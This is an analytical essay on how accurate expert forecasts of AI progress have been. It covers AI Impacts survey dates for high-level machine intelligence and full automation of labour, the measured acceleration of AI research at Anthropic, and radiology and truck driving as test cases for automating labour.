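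The early milestones could help here, because they show the same effect. The 12 clear successes by mid-2026 are closer to the 13 or so implied by the 2016 respondents' probabilities than to the 18 implied by their years. So far, that favours the respondents who gave probabilities, and so the later of the two HLMI dates. But the count is probably too low, and a final figure of 15 or 16 would be about halfway between the formats, which would support the analysts' practice of combining them. Either result would apply to HLMI only if the format distorts forecasts of 20 or 30 years in the same way as forecasts of ten.

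AI Impacts has also estimated the date of HLMI without asking respondents for a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At that pace, the median area in the 2023 survey would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, so this estimate is probably too long for their own areas. But HLMI depends on the slowest area, not the median one, and some kinds of work may not belong to any area of AI research. The estimate therefore shows only that the HLMI date fits researchers' impressions of their own work, not that the date is right.

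### Tasks that moved later while HLMI moved earlier

At first sight, forecasts for particular tasks and forecasts for HLMI have not moved together. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those in the 2016 survey and report that 15 had moved later in the 2022 and 2023 waves and three had moved earlier. Over the same period, the HLMI forecast moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047. If respondents worked out their HLMI dates from their expectations about particular tasks, the two sets of dates should move in the same direction.

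Much of this conflict disappears when the period is divided at 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone slipped by about three years, as Alexander found, while HLMI moved by only one. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, with an average shift of one year earlier across all 32, and HLMI moved 13 years earlier. These shifts are closer in proportion than in years. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%. The same proportional cut would have moved a task expected in 2030 to 2028. The tasks' actual average shift of one year was smaller, but in the same direction. The tasks and HLMI therefore moved in the same direction in the one period when both changed noticeably.

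The early dates for HLMI also moved later. The group forecast reached a 10% chance in 2025 in the 2016 survey and in 2027 in the 2023 survey, so respondents had come to think HLMI less likely by the mid-2020s, though more likely by the middle of the century. Someone who believes that one system can do many tasks could consistently hold both views. In 2016 most AI programs did one thing each, so a researcher might have expected AI to master some tasks soon and the rest one by one over decades. Someone who had seen a single language model do many things could expect the rest to follow much more quickly.

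There is also only weak evidence that the respondents had changed, rather than their opinions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016, and the conferences were the same. In 2023, people who had published at the original two venues and people from the four new ones gave HLMI dates only about three months apart and FAOL dates six years apart, compared with shifts of 13 and 48 years since 2022. The regional mix could have changed too, but respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest, so even a rise of 20 percentage points in their share would bring the date forward by only about two years. More hopeful respondents would probably also give earlier dates for the tasks, not later ones.

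Changing fashions are a better explanation for why the dates moved. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and gave respondents a reason to reconsider. The change counts in their favour if they were responding to real evidence about AI, but against them if they were responding to news coverage, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023, which allow a more direct test of whether respondents derive the distant date from the near ones. Each person dated four tasks, and most also dated HLMI or FAOL. Anyone could check whether people who gave late dates for tasks also gave late dates for HLMI, after allowing for the question format. A strong link might reflect general optimism instead of a chain of reasoning. But if there were no link, it would be hard to claim that both kinds of forecast come from one judgement.

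### One date from two questions

Adamczewski argues that a survey with two headline results lets readers choose the one they prefer. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Most readers therefore see the earlier date, for HLMI, without learning that the survey also gave a later one for FAOL.

He solves this by treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pooling the answers, with equal weight for each version. The table compares his result with his recalculation of the original method's result. The recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, compared with the published 2116.

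| Answers used | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than either separate forecast because Adamczewski takes the median of people's probabilities in each year, while Grace and colleagues take the average. Pooling alone could not have this effect. If 30% of respondents give an event almost no chance by some year, the average can't be much above 70%, however sure everyone else is, but the median passes 80% as soon as half the respondents do. The median therefore gives less weight to people who expect full automation in many centuries or never, and to the minority who expect it very soon.

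Adamczewski rates this switch as having a high impact on the numbers, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He is much more confident about replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points, but that hardly changes the group result. The 2073 date also depends on the equal weighting. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so counting every answer once would have produced an earlier date.

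He advises against quoting any single year and prefers to say that experts give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range leaves out most of the disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For 2100, one large cluster gave full automation almost no chance and another thought it nearly certain, so a group forecast of about 50% matches the opinion of very few respondents.

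Adamczewski accepts that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so heavily on wording. He replies that earlier analysts already combined answers given in years with answers given in probabilities, and that anyone who objects to pooling should object to that too. The reply is fair, but the year and probability formats ask about the same event, so any difference between their answers must be an error in at least one. Respondents might think of HLMI and FAOL as different events, in which case the pooled date of 2073 would not be a forecast for either.

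### When an average of conflicting answers helps

Conflicting answers can still produce a useful average if the truth lies between them. Suppose one way of asking gives a wait of a years and another gives a longer wait of b years. If the true wait is somewhere between the two, then

error of the midpoint ≤ (b − a) / 2

The two formats of the 2023 HLMI question gave waits of 17 and 34 years, so the midpoint can be wrong by at most 8.5 years, which is respectable for a forecast of this kind. In the 2024 wave, the waits for HLMI and FAOL were 18 and 74 years. Their midpoint is 2070 and could be wrong by 28 years in either direction, which is too vague for most plans.

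If the truth lies outside the range of the two forecasts, their average is less accurate than the nearer one. For example, if machines overtake people at everything in 2035, the HLMI date of 2042 will be seven years late and the midpoint 35 years late. Averaging is therefore most useful when there is some reason to think that different wordings push people's answers to opposite sides of the truth. The milestones may soon provide such a reason for the two formats, but nothing comparable exists for HLMI and FAOL.

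Changes between waves may be more trustworthy than the dates themselves. If a question's wording always lengthens the predicted wait by the same factor, that factor cancels out when one wave's wait is divided by another's. Between 2022 and 2024, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 18 (53%), and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 74 (48%). Two separate groups, answering questions that produced very different dates, both cut the wait roughly in half. That is decent evidence that the profession came to see full automation as much closer, whichever question's dates one prefers. The two questions did not agree between 2016 and 2022, when the wait for HLMI shortened and the wait for FAOL grew.

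Some decisions don't depend on settling the conflict. A government that would prepare for full automation if it had a 2% chance within 20 years can go ahead, because the median answer is at least 2% for three of the four versions of the question, and the fourth is known only to be below 10%. A government that would act only at 25% has to decide which question's answers to believe, because both HLMI figures are above 25% and both FAOL figures are below it.

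The early record is of a little use to such a government, because accuracy on the milestones supports the HLMI date of 2042 somewhat better than the FAOL date of 2098. The milestones are tasks, and respondents judged their feasibility, so they resemble the HLMI question more than the FAOL one. But respondents dated the milestones one at a time, and HLMI requires every task to be feasible, including the last. If the FAOL group gave such a late date because it had thought harder about what would come last, accurate forecasts of the early tasks are no reason to prefer the HLMI group's answer.

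## From narrow tasks to human-level research

The early milestones are single tasks, but HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task. Replacing human AI researchers also requires machines to do a whole set of tasks, though a smaller one. Researchers choose questions, design experiments, write and run code, and judge what the results mean. If a machine can do all but one of these things, a person still has to do the remaining one.

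### The last task sets the date

Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, each with a 90% chance of being feasible by 2045. If the tasks become feasible independently, the chance that all of them are feasible by then is

P(all 20) = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If one advance would make all the tasks feasible together, the chance that all of them are feasible is 90%. Two experts could therefore agree about every task and disagree by 78 percentage points about the job. The AI Impacts surveys ask for the date of each task separately, so even perfect answers would not show which expert was right.

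The number of tasks matters for dates too. Suppose each task has an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and a task still standing has the same chance of falling in every year. With n independent tasks, the wait until there is an even chance that all are feasible is the t that satisfies

[1 − (1/2)^(t/10)]ⁿ = 1/2

| Tasks in the job | Median wait for all of them, if independent | Median wait, if they fall together |
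|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 30 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 49 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 72 years | 10 years |

An expert could be right about each of 100 tasks individually and still be wrong by 62 years about when AI will master the last of them, by wrongly assuming that AI would master them all at the same time. The 2016 respondents' forecast of 45 years for HLMI is close to the figure for 20 independent tasks, although nothing suggests that they reasoned this way.

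Real tasks also differ in difficulty. If 19 of the 20 tasks are certain to be feasible by 2045 and the other has a 30% chance, the whole job has a 30% chance. Success on the 19 should change the forecast for the whole job only if it is also evidence about the remaining task.

A reader who can't decide whether tasks become feasible independently or together can average the two probabilities. This gives a 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 90% = 51% chance that all 20 tasks will be feasible by 2045. Most of the uncertainty about the job then comes from how the tasks are linked, rather than from when any single task becomes feasible.

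The early record can't be strong evidence about both the experts' skill and the last task, however closely tasks are linked. If the link is strong, AI's success on the 32 milestones is good evidence about the last task, but the milestones amount to only a few independent tests of the experts. Unlinked milestones would test the experts more thoroughly, but success on them would be no evidence about the last task.

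### Easy tasks and a general method

There is good reason to expect the last research task to be unlike the early ones. People who write survey questions look for tasks with a clear test of success. So do AI companies, because a system can learn by trial and error only if something can score its attempts. The survey's tasks are therefore likely to suit current training methods. A program can quickly check whether a list is in order, but whether a research question deserves a year's work may stay unclear for years, and specialists may still disagree after that.

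Progress on narrow tasks may carry over to research because a single language model now writes code, solves contest problems and answers questions, so improving the model improves its work on many tasks at once. Most AI research also takes place on computers, so slow progress in robotics would hold back HLMI but need not hold back the automation of AI research.

Many AI researchers expect coding ability to lead to research ability. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project by itself, and finally runs whole research cycles. One researcher at a leading company said that a model very good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The researchers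 disagreed about the timing and about what would happen after that point. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

The agreement of 17 out of 25 participants about the path is weaker evidence than it appears. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. People who doubt that the subject deserves attention were unlikely to be included. The interviewers also defined research automation loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, which is far less than doing a researcher's whole job.

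In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. If academics generally expect research automation later than company researchers do, the survey dates lean towards the academics' view. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because although company researchers have seen systems that academics haven't, they also have careers and often money invested in the outcome.

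### What researchers predicted for their own job

In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to take about a century to replace them. The table shows the median forecasts from Grace and colleagues' survey, grouped by where respondents took their first degree.

| First degree | Years until "AI researcher" is fully automatable | Years until all occupations are |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 80 | 131 |
| Asia | 109 | 104 |
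| North America | 124 | 169 |

Taken literally, the middle row is impossible. AI researcher is one of the occupations, so machines can't become able to do every job five years before they can do that one. The gap is small enough to come from the curve-fitting, since half the respondents gave probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead and the rest of their forecast was extrapolated. But it shows how imprecise a forecast of 109 years is.

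The larger conflict is between the predictions for AI researchers and those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task an AI researcher does. The predicted date for automating AI researchers' work is 79 years later than the date for HLMI among respondents with first degrees from Asia, and 50 years later among those with first degrees from North America. The same effect appeared for surgeons, so it is probably due more to asking about an occupation than to anything special about research.

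The source table also seems to contain an error. The figures for truck drivers are 31 to 46 years in the table but 11 years in the paper's abstract, and the table's figures for surgeons and shop staff don't match the abstract either. The labels for these three jobs are probably mixed up with one another. This probably doesn't affect the row for AI researchers, because its figures are far too high for any of the other three jobs.

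Grace and colleagues report that "AI researcher" was the only one of the four occupations with an earlier date in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Respondents pushed the others back. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for "AI researcher" moved earlier by more than HLMI's 13 years but less than FAOL's 48. Respondents know this job best, and they may have noticed how useful language models were in their own work before they saw any effect on surgery or driving.

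The 2023 survey also asked about parts of a researcher's job. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028, and of replicating a machine learning paper by about the mid-2030s. They put writing a machine learning paper more than ten years away, among the most distant tasks on the list. This order makes sense because writing a new paper requires finding a question, a method and a result, all of which are already available to someone replicating one.

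Automating AI research could bring forward the dates for automating everything else. In 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. This acceleration would make little difference to the date of full automation of labour if AI researchers were among the last to be replaced, as the 2016 dates imply, but if they are among the first, the remaining jobs could be automated much sooner than a forecast based on steady progress would suggest.

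Other forecasters do expect AI to automate research early. In a February 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa used a model with only eight parameters to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The remaining 1% could still need people, so even if this forecast is correct, machines might not be able to replace AI researchers.

### Trying agents on unpublished research

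The most direct test of research ability is to give AI an open question and ask specialists to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two NeurIPS projects. The projects were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

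We would expect this result from the last-task argument. The agents could do the engineering, which includes many of the skills that the early milestones test, but they failed at the rest of the work, and that was enough to make both projects fail.

Two projects are very few, however. If agents succeed on a share p of such questions, the chance of two failures in a row is

(1 − p)²

which is 25% even if they succeed half the time. At the usual 5% level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. Twenty failures in twenty attempts would rule out rates above 14%. The original authors were also judging a machine's answer to their own question, and might have preferred their own approach. And the companies have trained stronger models since July, so the result can't show what AI could do by November.

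### What the companies report about themselves

The companies' own figures are more favourable. All of those in this part are self-reported.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the July study, because a system that follows someone else's plan doesn't have to decide which plan is worth following. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using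 AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude, its AI model, "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The trend may be real even if the percentages are wrong, provided the models applied the same standards throughout. But an average across projects can rise quickly while the most important projects still depend entirely on people.

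Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside researchers from METR have since examined Anthropic's internal data. A small team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's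 models.

METR compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
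| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers together | 1.4 |

The last row shows the doubling may not be typical of the industry. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

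According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration in progress, and guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. If it has risen to only 1.3, it would have reached 1.06 without AI. AI's contribution would be dramatic in the first case and smaller but still meaningful in the second.

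METR's measure may overstate AI's abilities. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. The early milestones are mostly well-specified tasks too. METR's main number is therefore evidence that AI helps people build models that do better on such tasks, but it doesn't measure how much better the models have become at research.

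Staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had said about a previous model a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

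The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of his range is the bottom of METR's. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, by contrast, had predicted the 2025 score on the research benchmark RE-Bench almost exactly. The comparison is not a fair one, because different people were forecasting a different year, but it suggests that the pace of research is harder to predict than scores on research-like tasks.

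### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information, and METR discloses that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions was removed. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on removed material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

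Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it doesn't make the conclusion easier to verify.

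Critics have also questioned METR's independence, because its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has since tightened its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time.

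One episode suggests that outside access was useful. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. A company's published figures about itself can therefore be too low as well as too high, so correcting for self-interest doesn't always mean lowering the estimate of AI's contribution.

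Research from OpenAI is a reason for caution about the size of the effect. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published it the week after METR's report and had richer data. On a measure similar to METR's, it found only a small increase in how fast OpenAI's models were improving, even though many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. This result is also self-reported. But two leading companies that both use AI heavily in research have reported very different figures. Until someone explains the difference, a doubling is better read as one company's result than as a fact about AI research in general.

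### Faster research and automated research

A doubling of overall progress could imply a much larger effect on individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the removed evidence.

AI models improve both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate and total progress doubles, the rate of progress in methods must be multiplied by

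(1 + s) / s

The speed-up in discovering better methods is 3 times if methods used to supply half the progress, and 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Discovering methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that it is close to the 12 times that staff reported.

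The match is less convincing than it looks, because a different calculation fits the same two numbers. Suppose AI makes people k times as fast at a share a of their work and no faster at the rest. The overall speed-up is then

1 / [(1 − a) + a/k]

If k is 12 and a is 55%, this comes to about 2. Staff thinking mainly of the work AI helps with would then report a factor of 12, even though the company's research as a whole went only about twice as fast.

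In Cotra's account, better AI speeds up researchers further, progress accelerates again, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In the other account, the 45% of the work that AI can't help with soon limits progress. Even infinitely fast help with the other 55% would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2, unless AI also learned to do some of the 45%. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi notes, so the public can't tell which account the evidence favours.

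Neither account describes AI automating the job. The survey question is about when unaided machines can do it, and a researcher who works ten times as fast is still doing part of the work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed, but the threshold depends on speed, so a company could cross it while still needing all its researchers.

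If AI speeds up research, human-level research may arrive sooner even while people remain involved. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the remaining research tasks may become feasible in half the time. Someone who expected AI to replace researchers after 30 years of progress at the old rate should then expect it after about 15, even if no early milestone closely resembles the last task. This reason for expecting an earlier date doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting skill.

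### What a research benchmark leaves open

RE-Bench comes closer to research than any of the early milestones that AI has clearly met. It consists of seven machine learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor or fine-tuning a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI notes that the 2025 record of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems.

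AI can average above 1 without matching the experts on every problem, because high scores on some problems offset low scores on others. For example, hypothetical scores of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.55 would also average 1.13, though two of the five are below the human level. Automating a job depends on the weakest necessary skill, so a forecaster could predict the average perfectly and still know little about when the job will be automatable.

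The problems are also much tidier than real research. Epoch AI describes them as "clean", with quick feedback and little parallel work, whereas researchers at a large company deal with millions of lines of code. Somebody has already chosen each problem and decided how to measure success. The agents in the July study were also given their questions, but they had no automatic measure of their progress towards a good answer, and both of their results failed.

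An accurate forecast also didn't require much insight into research. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average possible, so they probably hadn't looked closely at how the scoring worked. Those near the median tended to extrapolate from past rates of improvement. This is a sensible way to forecast a benchmark, but it requires a series of past scores, which nobody has for choosing good research questions.

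### Which early milestones resembled research

A few tasks in the AI Impacts surveys do overlap with research, and they differ in how much of it they cover.

| Task | First asked | What it shares with research | Use as evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2016 | Writing code to a specification | Met, but covers only routine engineering |
| Equations governing a virtual world | 2016 | Running experiments and inferring a general law | Respondents expected it in about 2031, and there is no clear success yet |
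| Publishable theorems | 2016 | Choosing what to prove as well as proving it | Open |
| Fine-tuning a language model | 2023 | A standard step in building AI systems | Probably met, given what agents did in July, but covers only engineering |
| Replicating a machine learning paper | 2023 | A whole experiment with a known question and result | Expected by the mid-2030s, so an early success would be informative |
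| Writing a machine learning paper | 2023 | Most of a researcher's work on one project | The closest match, and the hardest to judge |

Only the coding tasks count as evidence so far. The 2016 respondents were too cautious about software, so they were probably also too cautious about the engineering part of their own job. The July study and the companies' reports support the same conclusion. These results don't show whether the respondents judged the rest of the job correctly, because no milestone that requires choosing a worthwhile question has yet been clearly met or reached its predicted date.

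Replicating and writing papers could test whether errors in predicting early milestones extend to predictions of human-level research. If AI manages both long before the dates respondents gave in 2023, their forecasts for replacing AI researchers are probably too late as well. If it replicates papers years early but still can't write ones that specialists accept, the error will be limited to engineering, and the date for replacing AI researchers will depend on a skill the early milestones didn't measure.

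## From narrow tasks to the automation of labour

A prediction that AI will automate work can mean that a machine will be able to do a task, that it will be able to do a whole job, that employers will use it, or that fewer people will have the job. The early milestones are about tasks, full automation of labour (FAOL) is about jobs, and much of the public debate is about employment.

### Four claims about automation

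| Claim | What would show it | Whether the AI Impacts survey asks for its date |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can do the task | A fair test against people | Yes, for the milestones and HLMI |
| A machine can do the job | A machine that does all the work unaided, better and more cheaply than people | Yes, for four occupations and FAOL |
| Employers use the machine | Usage records, or surveys of firms such as those the US Census Bureau runs | No |
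| Employment falls because of it | Payroll data, compared with what would have happened without AI | No |

The survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL refer to when automation becomes feasible, not when it is adopted, so labour statistics can't directly confirm or refute them. Everyone might still have a job even after machines could do all the work, because the law requires a person or because firms haven't yet adopted the machines.

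Employment can also fall long before a machine can do the whole job. If AI halves the time a job takes and customers want no more of the product, employers need only half as many people, though those who remain may still do things that no machine can.

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI's course. These factors matter far more to whether a hospital lets a program diagnose cancer than to whether a program can sort a list.

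### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", as quoted in The New Republic. He added that it might take ten years, a period that ended in 2026. He wanted people to stop training radiologists immediately. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

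The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic task without human help, and that was within his expertise. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on matters outside it. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. The distinction is fair, but few people who heard his remark about the coyote would have thought he was talking only about image analysis.

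The forecast was only partly right, even about images. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most look for one condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. General-purpose models can attempt any scan, but *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) found that qualified radiologists beat GPT-5 and four other leading models on 50 difficult cases. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

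The evidence from breast screening is more extensive. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. They measured accuracy as the chance that a system scores a woman with cancer higher than a woman without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. The average was 89%, but they would expect anything from 73% to 96% in a new screening programme. They found no sign that accuracy depended on a study's year of publication.

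AI has also helped in ordinary practice. In MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's public screening programme, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports 12% fewer cancers found between screenings in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the decade's evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist.

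Over the same ten years, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026, 7,469 posts were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that radiologists now use AI to decide which scans to read first, to improve image quality and to help summarise reports. A radiology residency often takes five or six years, so hospitals would now have an even worse shortage if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice.

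### Why the profession grew

Some of the obstacles to replacing radiologists are legal and financial. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Works in Progress reports that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes by itself. These restrictions would limit adoption even if machines could do the whole job.

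The job also involves more than reading images. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time on this, and the rest on things like supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. One reader of the article objected that the remaining 64% included meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do. A typical radiologist therefore probably spends more than 36% of their working time on images.

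Whether saved time turns into lost jobs depends on demand. If AI cuts the hours of work per scan by a share c, the total hours of work stay the same only if the number of scans grows by

c / (1 − c)

A Stanford team led by Curtis Langlotz has projected how much time AI could save over five years. Ridley's *Week in Review* puts the saving at 33%, while Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* puts it at up to 49%.

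| Cut in hours per scan | Growth in scans that would offset it |
|---|---|
| 33%, the Stanford projection | 49% |
| 36%, if AI did all the image reading in the 2012 study | 56% |
| 49%, the highest Stanford projection | 96% |

Langlotz's team thinks job losses are unlikely, because the workforce is fairly static and the number of scans keeps growing. But according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 17% every five years. At that pace, a 33% cut would leave about a fifth less work for radiologists. The team's conclusion depends on faster growth or on a shortage of radiologists large enough to offset that loss.

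Faster growth is plausible, because reading scans faster can increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% on CT scans. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs and imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Gans argues that radiologists seemed to be at clear risk from AI, so if even they are doing well, people in less exposed jobs should have less to fear. However, radiologists have unusual legal protection, because a doctor has to sign off each decision. Content moderation has no such requirement, and machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Most radiology systems of the past decade could also answer only one question each, so their failure to replace radiologists is weak evidence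 about what a system that could answer most of those questions would do.

### Truck drivers and shop assistants

The 2016 survey respondents saw an even chance that machines would be able to replace truck drivers by 2027 and retail salespeople by 2031. A later version of Grace and colleagues' paper resolves the apparent mix-up in the regional figures for individual occupations. Its figures, converted here from numbers of years to dates, are consistent with the paper's abstract.

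| Where respondents took their first degree | Truck driver | Retail salesperson | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2029 | 2035 | 2062 |
| North America | 2027 | 2036 | 2057 |
| Asia | 2026 | 2026 | 2047 |

Two of the dates predicted by respondents with Asian degrees have therefore arrived. These respondents expected retail work to be automated about ten years earlier than respondents with North American degrees did, so the timing of its automation could eventually show which group was more accurate.

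Some trucks already drive themselves along fixed highway routes. Highway driving is the longest task in the job, but drivers also deal with city streets, bad weather, loading bays and breakdowns. Under the survey's definition, a truck that needs a remote operator is not "unaided", and the machine must also cost less than a driver. A driverless trip between two depots therefore shows that a machine can do one task, but not that truck driving is fully automatable. The overall date is also still a year away, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure.

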